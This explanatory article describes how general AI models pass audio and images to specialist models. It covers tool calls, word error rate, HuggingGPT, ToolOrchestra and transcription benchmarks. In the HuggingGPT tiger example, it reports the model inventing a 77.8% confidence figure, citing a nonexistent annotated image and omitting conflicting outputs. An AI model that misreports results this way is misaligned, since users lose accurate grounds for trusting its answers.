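# How general AI models delegate perception to specialised models

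## What it means for a model to delegate hearing or sight

General AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini write and translate text, produce computer code, answer questions and often interpret images or sound. A *specialist model* does one narrow job. For example, Whisper turns speech into text, and SAM (short for Segment Anything Model) marks out the separate objects in a picture. When a general model receives a recording or a photograph, it can process the file directly, or it can pass the file to a specialist, often one that another company runs, and continue from the result.

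*Delegation* means that one model hands part of a task to another and uses the result. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this "delegated perception" when the task is hearing or sight, and describes it as the earliest and most modular way to connect a language model to anything other than text. HuggingGPT, a 2023 research system, worked this way. Developers can pick a strong tool for each job, but the specialist has to turn a sound or an image into words, and whatever the words leave out is lost. The survey judges that loss to be small for speech and larger for images and video, where a written description drops detail about space and time. Some general models have no alternative to delegating hearing. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for example, says that current Claude models accept text and images, and doesn't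 mention audio.

Most people use AI models only through products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Someone who uploads a recording to such a product gets a single answer, but models from more than one company may have contributed to it.

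An *agent* is a model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents. A model doesn't need to be an agent to delegate, because a single call is enough.

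### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a half-hour recording of a staff meeting to an office assistant and types, "Who agreed to do what?" The assistant is an application, ordinary software that a company's developers wrote around a general model that cannot take in sound. The developers also have an account with a transcription company.

The application first sends the general model the user's question, a line of text with the file's name and number, and a description of each tool that the model may call. A simplified description could look like this:

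```
{
  "name": "transcribe_recording",
  "description": "Turns speech in an uploaded file into text,
                  with a label for each speaker. Use it when the
                  user asks what people said in a recording.",
  "parameters": {
    "file_id": "number of the uploaded file",
    "languages": "languages to expect (optional)"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies the operations and the model determines when to call them, but the model never runs anything itself. It receives the tool's description and, later, the result, but never the code behind the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the description takes up part of the model's limited input and that the developer pays for that text.

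The user's question concerns the content of a recording, so the model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that takes the place of a reply to the user:

```
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "transcribe_recording",
  "input": { "file_id": "83", "languages": ["en"] }
}
```

The identifier lets the application match the result to the request, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. This matters when a model issues several requests at once.

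So far nothing has happened to the recording. The application now reads the request, finds file 83 in its own storage and sends the sound to the transcription company, perhaps with some hints. The service that OpenAI sells for this purpose accepts a file of up to 25 megabytes together with a free-text prompt, a list of keywords and the expected languages. It returns a *transcript*, the text of the recording. An older OpenAI model, which the company will shut down in February 2027, also returns a speaker label and a start and end time for each segment. The invented specialist does the same, and twelve minutes into the meeting its output looks like this:

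| Start | End | Speaker | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:04 | 12:08 | A | Tomas, can you book the room for the review? |
| 12:09 | 12:11 | B | Yes, I'll do it today. |
| 12:13 | 12:15 | A | Ruth, what about the budget? |
| 12:16 | 12:20 | C | I will send the budget to Anna before Friday morning. |

The application then calls the general model again, with everything from the first request plus the tool call and the transcript. The model matches the labels to names from the way the speakers address each other, picks out the commitments from half an hour of talk, and answers that Tomas will book the room today and Ruth will send the budget to Anna before Friday morning. If it had needed something else, such as the staff list, it could have issued another tool call, and the loop would have repeated.

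| Step | User sees | Application sees | General model sees | Specialist model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Recording and question | Recording and question | Question, file name, tool description | Nothing |
| Request | At most a progress notice | The tool call | The tool call it wrote | Nothing |
| Transcription | At most a progress notice | Recording going out, transcript coming back | Nothing | Recording and any hints |
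| Return | At most a progress notice | Transcript | Transcript | Nothing |
| Answer | The answer | The answer | The answer it wrote | Nothing |

The general model receives a transcript instead of the recording, so a laugh or a long hesitation reaches it only if the specialised model transcribed it. The general model also needs no information about who produced the transcript, so the developers could replace the transcription company without changing the tool's description.

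### Word error rate

Half of the assistant's answer is false. What Ruth said was "I will not send the budget to Ana before Friday." The usual measure of such mistakes is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. To count them, a program lines up the transcript with a correct text using the fewest possible edits. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure. Suppose Ruth spoke ten words. The transcript has "Anna" for "Ana" (one substitution), lacks "not" (one deletion) and ends with "morning", which nobody said (one insertion). The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.3, or 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because the denominator includes only the spoken words. Twelve wrong words in place of Ruth's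 ten would make ten substitutions and two insertions, or 120%.

The formula gives every error the same weight, a limitation that *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out. In Ruth's sentence, the misspelt name does little harm, but the missing "not" turns a refusal into a promise. In *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) likewise contrast a missing filler word with a missing negation.

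The basic formula doesn't account for a problem specific to meetings, *diarization*, which means working out which speaker said which words. If the specialist had returned every word correctly but put Ruth's sentence under Tomas's label, the basic error rate would be zero, but the answer to "Who agreed to do what?" would still be wrong. Some of the variants that von Neumann and colleagues compare score each speaker's words separately, so a mislabelled sentence counts as missing words for one person and extra words for another.

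Even for a single speaker, a transcription system's error rate can depend heavily on how the person speaks. Mansoor and colleagues streamed English dictations to eleven transcription systems. On messages that one person read in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal error rates, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, and missing words made up almost all of the difference. The whispered set had only 16 messages, all from the same reader, but a further test with 107 speakers also found large differences between systems in how many whispered words they missed. Error rates also depend on scoring rules. Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" as an error where the correct text had "7", whereas public benchmarks usually standardise such differences before scoring, so rates from two separate tests may not be comparable.

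### Cascade, optional tool or native audio

The office assistant could have reached its answer without a tool call. In a *cascade*, developers fix the order in advance, so every recording goes to a transcription model and a general model then reads the text. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends a cascade with a third stage, which turns the reply into speech, for developers who want to be able to see or replace each stage. They can store the transcript, or run policy checks on it before the general model responds.

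A cascade discards how people spoke. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) calls such systems "inherently lossy" for this reason, and *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measured the effect in 206 cases where the voice carried a cue that ought to affect a decision. A cascade of Whisper and an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted by only 0.01 between the recording and the plain transcript, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more literal transcript that kept fillers and repetitions made no difference, but tags for emotion and background sounds raised the shift slightly, to 0.06. This suggests that part of the loss comes from what developers ask the specialist to write down, and that they can recover some of it without changing the general model.

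With an optional tool, as in the meeting example, the general model can skip transcription when the user only wants the file renamed, or request it again with a different language. Anthropic warns that each call adds at least one extra round trip, which can outweigh the work itself when the task is small. The model can also fail in a new way, by answering without calling the tool at all. One of OpenAI's code samples stops with an error when this happens. Developers can prevent it with a setting that forces the model to call a particular tool, but the arrangement then behaves much like a cascade.

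With *native audio*, the general model takes in sound directly, without a specialist model. It does this either through a separate encoder that converts sound into a form the language model can use, or through one network that processes sound and text together. According to Google's *Audio understanding*, Gemini represents each second of audio as 32 tokens, the small units that a model processes, so a half-hour meeting comes to 57,600 tokens. Gemini can label speakers, detect emotion and interpret sounds such as birdsong or sirens. Some information is still lost, because Google's software compresses the audio and merges multiple channels into one before the model processes it. If the office had recorded each person on a separate microphone, the model would not receive those recordings separately. For dedicated real-time transcription, Google directs developers to its specialist speech-to-text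 service.

### Who chose, what crossed and who can check

Three questions separate one case of delegation from another, and the meeting example has a definite answer to each.

The developers chose the transcription company, and the general model chose only whether to call it and for which file. In a cascade, the model doesn't have even that choice. An agent that can search the web and run code might have far more choice, and could choose a supplier that no developer had listed. Willison argues that accountability is still unique to people, and on that view a person has to answer for a supplier that a model picked.

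The user wanted two facts, but the transcription company received the whole half hour of audio, including every voice and any gossip before the agenda began, and returned only text. Software between the general model and the specialist can change both what is sent and what is returned. When Mansoor and colleagues put a filter in front of Whisper that dropped audio it classed as silence, the word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Anyone who saw only the transcripts would probably have attributed the errors to Whisper. Keywords supplied as hints can also cause errors, and OpenAI advises developers to test whether theirs make terms appear in the transcript that nobody spoke.

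The general model might flag a garbled sentence, but "I will send the budget" is grammatical and fits the conversation, so it might not notice the missing "not". The specialist had the audio but no information about what the user wanted to know. The application held both the recording and the transcript, but ordinary code cannot tell whether they agree, although developers could pay for a second transcription and compare the two. OpenAI recommends going back to the original audio when a text model has corrected a transcript, and doing so here would have revealed the error. Ruth's sentence starts at 12:16 and lasts four seconds, so the user can check it in less time than it takes to read the answer, provided that the assistant kept the recording and shows where in it each commitment was made. With native audio, there may be no transcript to consult, and a user who requests one gets it from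 the same model whose answer is in doubt.

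## How HuggingGPT chose among specialist models

In the meeting example, developers chose the office assistant's only transcription tool. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia, built a system in which the general model chose the specialist itself. They connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models with written descriptions of what they do. The versions of ChatGPT's underlying models they used worked only with text. They reasoned that words can describe any model's function, so a language model could read the descriptions and manage specialists for images, sound and video.

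HuggingGPT covered 24 types of task. One was speech recognition, where the candidates included a model tuned for English. Most of the paper's examples concern images, and one shows both the method's strength and its main weakness.

### A question about a tiger

A user supplies a photograph and asks what the animal is and what it's doing. HuggingGPT handles the request in four stages.

HuggingGPT begins with *task planning*. ChatGPT receives the request, a list of task types and some worked examples, and writes a structured list of tasks. Each entry gives the task's type, ID number and inputs, and any tasks that must finish first. For this photograph, ChatGPT planned three tasks: classify the image, answer the question "What is the animal doing?", and write a caption. The prompt's worked examples include the same question about a different file, so this request was easier to plan than an unfamiliar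 one.

The next stage is *model selection*. Hugging Face hosts too many models to describe in one prompt, so ordinary code first discards every model built for another type of task. It ranks the rest by number of downloads and keeps only the top few. ChatGPT reads the descriptions of these candidates and returns the name of one, with a reason. Shen and colleagues regard downloads as a rough sign of popularity and quality, but a better model with few downloads might never reach the shortlist. Downloads could also influence ChatGPT's final choice. When a user asked how many objects were in an airport photograph, HuggingGPT explained that it had chosen the object detector partly because it had the most downloads.

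In the *execution* stage, software runs the chosen models, handling independent tasks in parallel. It uses a local copy of a model if there is one and Hugging Face's servers otherwise. When one task needs the output of another, the plan contains a placeholder that the software fills in once the output exists. For a request to read an invoice aloud, for example, one model extracted the printed invoice number and a second turned that text into speech.

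The tiger photograph needed no placeholders, and the three specialists returned the following:

| Task | Output |
|---|---|
| Classify the image | tiger 88.6%, tiger cat 10.9% |
| Answer "What is the animal doing?" | sitting 82.9%, laying down 73.9%, resting 62.5% |
| Write a caption | "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock" |

In the last stage, *response generation*, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes the answer. It answered that the animal was a tiger and was lying down. This was a sensible way to combine conflicting outputs, because the classifier was confident about the tiger, and the caption, though wrong about the species, supported the lying posture, which the question-answering model had ranked second.

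The rest of the response was less reliable. It gave 77.8% confidence that the tiger was lying down, a number that appears in none of the outputs. It also referred to an image with a box drawn around the animal, although no task in the plan would have produced one. It didn't mention the zebra or that "sitting" had scored higher, so a user who read only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

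ChatGPT had no access to the photograph, so it could only compare the outputs with each other. It also couldn't call another specialist after seeing them, because HuggingGPT wrote its whole plan before any specialist ran. Shen and colleagues contrast this with AutoGPT, an experimental agent from the same period that planned one step at a time. They point out that step-by-step planning takes many more calls to the language model and can loop endlessly after one mistake. Even so, most current agents plan step by step, and an agent that received "tiger" and "zebra" for the same picture could run another classifier before answering.

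### How often the method worked

Shen and colleagues mainly tested planning. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write a reference plan for each. On requests that needed only one task, GPT-3.5 chose the same type of task as GPT-4 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Vicuna-7b and 6% for Alpaca-7b, two small open models. The scoring ignored the inputs a plan gave to each task, so a plan could count as correct even if it named the wrong file.

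GPT-4 wrote the reference plans for the larger set of requests, so the scores on that set mostly measure agreement with GPT-4, which was an imperfect planner. Human experts wrote the plans for another 46 harder requests. GPT-4 matched them on 41% of requests that needed a sequence of tasks and 58% of those with a branching structure, while GPT-3.5 matched them on 18% and 21%. Some mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives, since there is often more than one way to split up a request.

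A separate test followed requests to the end. Three experts judged the system on 130 requests, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Stage | Could run | Made sense for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 91.2% | 78.5% |
| Model selection | 93.9% | 84.3% |

With ChatGPT as the general model, the final result satisfied the request in 63.1% of cases, compared with 15.6% for Vicuna-13b and 6.9% for Alpaca-13b. All three had the same specialists available, so the quality of the general model had a very large effect. None of these measures shows whether ChatGPT picked the best specialist, because the experts counted a selection as sensible if it suited the request and didn't compare it with what another model on the shortlist would have returned.

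The paper reports several limits of the system. Plans might be impossible to carry out or needlessly long. Answers were slow because each request took several calls to the language model. The limit on prompt length restricted how many model descriptions ChatGPT could consider. ChatGPT's output sometimes did not follow the required format, which could stop the whole process.

Other groups published similar systems within weeks. Visual ChatGPT connected ChatGPT to models that describe, create and edit images. MM-REACT gave ChatGPT a set of vision specialists and represented each image by its file name, so the language model could refer to a picture it couldn't process. AudioGPT did the same for speech, music and other sounds, and added speech recognition and speech synthesis so users could talk to it. HuggingGPT was the most general of the four because it chose models from a public catalogue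 instead of using a set that researchers had connected by hand.

### What replaced the prompts

HuggingGPT's language models were not specially trained to call other models, so Shen and colleagues relied on instructions and examples, removed randomness from the output, and made formatting characters such as curly brackets slightly more likely. Developers no longer need such measures, because AI companies now train their models to write tool calls. OpenAI added this ability to its service for developers as "function calling" in June 2023, about three months after HuggingGPT appeared.

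*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two approaches to training for tool use. ToolkenGPT leaves the language model unchanged but represents each tool as an extra token that the model can produce like a word. ToolPlanner uses *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to produce those that score higher.

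Shared protocols replaced the connection to a single website, Hugging Face. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A transcription company can describe its service once in this format, and any compatible application can then retrieve the description and call the service. Hugging Face's catalogue listed models, but this kind of protocol can cover anything software can run, including databases and calendars.

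A general model that chooses between two transcription tools today still relies largely on descriptions of them, usually written by the companies that sell them. HuggingGPT also had download counts, a second, though crude, source of information.

### ToolOrchestra and the price of a good choice

A general model can choose badly even when it has accurate descriptions of its options. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, gave GPT-5 and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same four models to call. They told both to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 difficult questions. GPT-5 called itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5, the strongest option, 73% of the time, regardless of cost.

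Su and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B to choose among tools and called the result Orchestrator-8B. The tools included web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and larger general models such as GPT-5. None of them handled sound or images, so the results apply directly to choosing a model but only indirectly to perception.

They also changed the source of the descriptions by running each model on ten sample tasks and having another language model describe it based on its attempts, successes and failures. For example, the description of Qwen3-32B lists strength in biology and mistakes in the exact naming of chemicals. Such descriptions are much more useful for choosing a model than a developer's summary, although ten tasks give only a rough picture.

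Training rewarded three things: a correct result, low cost and delay, and use of the tools that the user preferred. In simplified notation, the reward for one attempt was:

```
R = p1*m1 + ... + pn*mn + pa*a + pc*c + pt*t   if the attempt solved the task
R = 0                                          if it did not
```

Here m1 to mn are the numbers of calls to each tool, *a* is correctness, and *c* and *t* are the negatives of the cost and the time taken. Each quantity is rescaled within a batch of attempts so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The *p* weights lie between 0 and 1 and represent what the user cares about.

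Suppose a user cares only about correctness and cost, and weighs them equally. One attempt solves the task for 10 cents, another solves it for 30 cents, and a third costs 5 cents but fails. Their rescaled cost scores are 0.8, 0 and 1. The first attempt's reward is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the second's is 1 + 0 = 1. The third gets 0 because it failed, even though it was the cheapest. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

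The weights can also express a preference for privacy. In one of the paper's examples, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so local search and two open models get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. A correct attempt then gets a higher reward the more often it calls those tools, which steers the model away from outside companies but could also encourage needless calls.

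Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices during training to keep the model from memorising particular tools. According to NVIDIA's article for developers, *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, the training material consisted of only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

The researchers tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects), FRAMES (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer-service tasks with tools). Costs and times are averages over the first two tests:

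| General model and its tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5, plus other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1, plus other models | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 52.5 cents | 25.6 min |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, plus other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
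| Orchestrator-8B, plus other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

Newer models have passed these scores, but the comparisons between rows are still informative. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, because it sent so much of the work to GPT-5-mini. Access to more models therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer. The last two rows compare the same small model, with the same tools, before and after training. Training cut the cost by two thirds and improved all three scores.

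Most of the savings came from using cheaper general models and search in place of GPT-5, and the narrow specialists contributed little. Orchestrator-8B averaged 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini and 1.8 to local search, but only 0.1 to the smaller mathematics model and almost none to the larger one. Speech is different because a text-only model has to call another system to get a transcript.

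Su and colleagues also replaced the available models with ones that Orchestrator-8B had not used in training. Orchestrator-8B still had the best scores and the lowest cost of the seven models in that test, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. The new set lacked GPT-5, so weaker tools probably explain some of the drop.

### Successors that handle sound and images

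Several papers developed this approach further in 2026. *AOrchestra* trained a general model to imitate expert examples of delegation, and *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* used the same format to call ordinary tools and other models. *E³-Orch* gave each available model a profile listing its abilities, its cost and the tools it could use, a more structured version of HuggingGPT's descriptions.

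The closest successor to HuggingGPT for perception is the system in *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its main model delegates the analysis of images, audio and video to other models, each running as an agent with its own tools. The main model decides which tasks depend on each other, runs the independent ones at the same time, and can delegate again once it has the results. HuggingGPT also ran tasks in parallel, but it had no second round of delegation.

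Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B for the main role. Orchestra-o1's training scored single decisions, whereas ToolOrchestra's had to run every attempt to the end to determine whether it succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each decision with an expert's decision in the same situation. The quality of the decision made up 60% of the score, the choice of tools 20%, and correct format and valid actions 10% each. This avoids running the specialists during training, but the reward depends on another model's judgement and has no separate term for cost.

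On OmniGAIA, a test that mixes text, images, audio and video, the trained 8B model scored 30.0%, compared with 20.8% for the best earlier open system. The score was 72.8% with GPT-5 in the main role. Gemini 3 Pro, which can process all of these inputs directly, scored 62.5%.

In the paper's tests, delegation beat native perception only when the system divided and scheduled the work well. GPT-5 with the same tools in an ordinary agent loop scored 53.9%, below Gemini 3 Pro. AOrchestra, also with GPT-5, scored only 40.0% and cost more than Orchestra-o1. Later experiments compare perception tools with a model's native perception more directly.

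### Interfaze and the case for fusion

All of these systems keep the specialist outside the general model. The company Interfaze objects to that separation, arguing that a tool call hides the specialist behind a function signature (the tool's name, its inputs and the form of its output). The general model gets the specialist's output but none of the computation that led to it. In the meeting example, the transcription model may have been nearly undecided between "I will send" and "I will not send", but the general model received only the words.

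A simpler solution to part of this problem is for a tool to return confidence scores and alternatives with its answer, as HuggingGPT's specialists did for the tiger. The objection is stronger for information that doesn't fit any output format, such as Ruth's tone of voice or the exact layout of a crowded page.

Interfaze's model has specialists built in, as separate networks that read text in images, detect objects and parts of a computer screen, and transcribe speech with speaker labels. Each network has an adapter that converts its internal signals into a numerical form the main language model can use directly, without needing a finished transcript or caption. A request activates only the networks it needs. The model also returns the specialists' raw data with its answer, including confidence scores, timestamps and object positions, so a user could find the uncertain moment in Ruth's sentence.

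The company reports a word error rate of 2.4% on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings, which is lower than the rates for similarly priced general models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. That comparison supports using specialists, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from fusing them. Specialists also helped an earlier version of Interfaze, which kept them as separate tools. Without the tools for reading text, diagrams and charts, its scores on two tests of diagrams and charts fell by 4 to 7 points. Its developers said its main weaknesses were delay and unnecessary tool calls, and fusion addresses both.

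Research on the wider question points in different directions. Mokaria and colleagues found that systems which fuse different kinds of input generally outperform those that first convert everything into language. Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the opposite view. If *Y* is the correct answer, *q* the question, and *E* the evidence that a system extracts from the inputs, they show that

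I(Y; E_delegated | q) > I(Y; E_native | q)

where *I* measures how much the evidence reveals about the answer. The proof is valid only under its assumptions, and these are demanding. Specialists must extract at least as much relevant information as the native model at every step, and more at one step or more. The general model must then combine their results without losing anything relevant. Interfaze's objection is that tool calls *do* lose relevant information, so the proof assumes away the point in dispute.

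Fusion makes a system less modular. HuggingGPT could use a new specialist as soon as its description was available, whereas adding a network to a fused model requires an adapter and training so that the main model can use the network's signals. Mokaria and colleagues likewise note that systems with separate encoders require training for their particular domain. Interfaze has released versions with open weights, so other developers can do this work themselves, but it still takes far more effort than editing a tool description.

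Fusion also requires access to the specialist's internal signals. Many transcription companies sell only a service that accepts audio and returns text, so a developer who prefers one of these services has to use a tool call or a cascade. However, with a fused model, a recording can stay within one company's systems, or on the customer's own computers if the weights are open.

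## What a dedicated transcription model offers in price, speed and accuracy

Developers who buy transcription services mostly compare the price per hour of audio, the wait for the transcript, and the share of words transcribed incorrectly. Mistral, a French AI company, released its third generation of speech models on 20 October 2026. *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post Mistral published on 1 December, explains how the transcription models work.

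Two of Mistral's models transcribe finished recordings. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 costs 0.35 cents a minute (21 cents an hour), and the larger Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 costs 0.4 cents (24 cents an hour). KIberblick's *Voxtral 3* (2026) lists a third model, for live speech, at 0.8 cents a minute and cites Mistral's claim that its delay is under half a second. The technical post lists Mini at 0.3 cents, but that was the previous generation's price, and Mistral's launch announcement, *Voxtral 3*, lists 0.35.

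Earlier Voxtral generations included models that anyone could download. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) points out that this generation has none, so customers who want to keep recordings on their own servers have to arrange that with Mistral's sales team.

### A transcriber made from a general model

Voxtral Transcribe 3 has three parts. An *encoder* converts sound into lists of numbers, an adapter condenses these to 12.5 lists per second of audio, and a *decoder*, which is a language model, writes the transcript. The decoder receives 45,000 lists for an hour of speech. Mistral trained the three parts together, so the specialised model combines audio processing with language processing, much as Interfaze recommends, even though customers receive only text.

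The decoders began as general text models. Mini uses Ministral 3B, and Small uses the much larger Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters. Mistral found that a larger text model helped with the names of medicines, places and well-known people. This makes sense, because the sound of a drug's name rarely determines its spelling, and a model trained on text about the drug is more likely to spell it correctly. The overall design comes from *Voxtral* (2025), which describes two general models that can chat about a recording as well as transcribe it.

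Other specialists have similar origins. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* reports that the most accurate English transcribers in its ranking, such as NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, IBM's Granite Speech and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, combined an audio encoder with a language model. These models tended to be slower than simpler designs.

Mistral trained Voxtral Transcribe 3 in four phases. The first and longest used a wide variety of audio. The second doubled the length of input the model can handle. In the third, the company used high-quality examples and gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the model. The last phase, *direct preference optimisation*, corrected particular faults by training the model to make better outputs more likely than worse ones.

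A single model can return several kinds of transcript because each request can include markers between the audio and the text. One marker makes the model identify the language, and others make it write speaker labels and times. Mistral's software inserts the markers that match the customer's settings, and the model generates the text that follows them.

The new models cover 53 languages, up from 13. Customers can specify the language in advance or let the model detect it. The models support all 24 official EU languages according to the launch announcement, but only 22 according to the technical post, so anyone with recordings in a smaller EU language should check the list.

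The decoder adds speaker labels as it writes the transcript, with a start and end time for each turn. According to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2*, the previous-generation model typically transcribed only one person when voices overlapped.

**Vocabulary.** A customer can send a list of expected terms, or a few sentences of background, with the audio. In the earlier meeting example, a staff list would probably have corrected "Anna" to "Ana", but it would not have restored Ruth's missing "not". The previous Voxtral accepted up to 100 words or phrases. A competitor released by Microsoft on 3 December accepts 10,000, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), which is enough for a hospital's whole list of medicines.

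**The end of a turn.** The live model's encoder can use only sound that has already arrived, whereas the other two models can use later words to clarify earlier ones. A separate component of the live model predicts whether the speaker has finished, and Le Recul reports that it combines acoustic cues with the meaning of the sentence. Meaning helps in cases like Mistral's own demonstration, where a caller gives a reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187." A detector that relied only on silence might take the pause as the end of the turn, and the assistant would then look up the wrong number.

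### Mistral's scores and what they measure

Mistral used FLEURS for its multilingual test, a collection of sentences read aloud, with about three hours of speech per language. It averaged the results over the 45 languages that all seven systems support, once with the language named in advance and once with automatic detection. For Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, it counted wrong characters instead of wrong words.

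The second test used recordings of meetings and telephone calls, and its error measure counts both wrong words and words attributed to the wrong speaker. A program joins all the words under each speaker label, tries every way of matching the labels to the real speakers, and keeps the match with the fewest errors. Mistral prefers this measure to older ones based on timing.

| System | Read sentences, 45 languages | Meetings and calls, with speakers |
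|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.0–4.1% | 18.4% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 4.0–4.1% | 20.3% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.5–4.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 4.5–6.1% | 38.4% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 4.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT Transcribe | 5.6–6.3% | not tested |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.9–16.0% | not tested |

Mistral's best model ties with Microsoft's on read sentences. The second column is a better guide for an office assistant, and the lowest error rate in it is above 18%. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe did well on read sentences but had more than twice that error rate in the second column, so a developer who used the first column to choose a meeting transcriber could pick a poor one.

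Makers also choose which competitors and languages to include. Microsoft ranks MAI-Transcribe-2.5 first on FLEURS with 4.5%, averaged over 64 languages. It says the model beat Scribe v3, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, GPT Transcribe and Whisper, but doesn't mention Voxtral. The 4.5% is not directly comparable with Mistral's 4.0%, because the extra languages may be harder.

A lower error rate doesn't always mean a more useful transcript. Hall (2026), in *Transcription without the fuss*, used three free models on a Mac mini to transcribe a four-person meeting from one of the collections in Mistral's second test. The error rates were 28% for NVIDIA's Parakeet, 33% for Whisper turbo and 35% for Whisper small. Hall then listened to 23 short clips while reading unlabelled transcripts, and for each clip chose the transcript that needed the least fixing. Hall chose Whisper small ten times and Parakeet four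 times. This was one listener's judgement, and the clips differed from the scored passages. The scoring may explain part of the reversal. The reference transcript included fillers such as "um", so leaving them out raised a model's error rate but made its transcript easier to read.

A model's average error rate can also hide mistakes in exact values, which matter much more than words like "the" when an agent acts on the transcript. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 phone numbers, file paths, commands and similar items. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet both had error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of these values and Parakeet only 78.8%.

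### Prices, speeds and errors in independent tests

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs transcription services on the same audio and compares each result with a human-verified transcript (*Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*). Half of the score comes from the firm's own AgentTalk recordings, and a quarter each from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. The figures below come from the late November 2026 edition of the firm's *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, with prices and speeds converted to an hour of audio. The last two rows show general models that received the audio directly.

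| Model | Word error rate | Price per hour | Time per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | $0.10 | 11 seconds |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1% | $0.24 | 74 seconds |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 2.2% | $0.21 | 43 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | $0.30 | 35 seconds |
| GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | $0.27 | 57 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2.8% | $1.09 | 6.6 minutes |
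| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal reasoning | 3.4% | $0.07 | 39 seconds |

In an hour of speech (about 9,000 words), GPT Transcribe would make roughly 300 errors and Voxtral Small about 190. Voxtral Mini would make nine more than Small, for three cents less and in a little over half the time. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (1.7%) and ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 (1.9%) had lower error rates than any service in the table. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, another dedicated model, does not appear in this ranking, which covers transcription of finished recordings.

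Microsoft's older model was already the cheapest and fastest of the five specialists in the table. Its successor, MAI-Transcribe-2.5, also costs 10 cents an hour and transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds, according to Microsoft's internal measurements. Mistral raised prices with its new generation. Live transcription, for example, went from 0.6 to 0.8 cents a minute.

The company that runs a model can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Whisper large-v3 is free to download, and three hosting companies in the ranking sell access to it. Its error rate was 4.1% on fal.ai, 4.5% on Together AI and 10.1% on Replicate. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause, but the gap could come from differences in how each host splits or prepares the audio.

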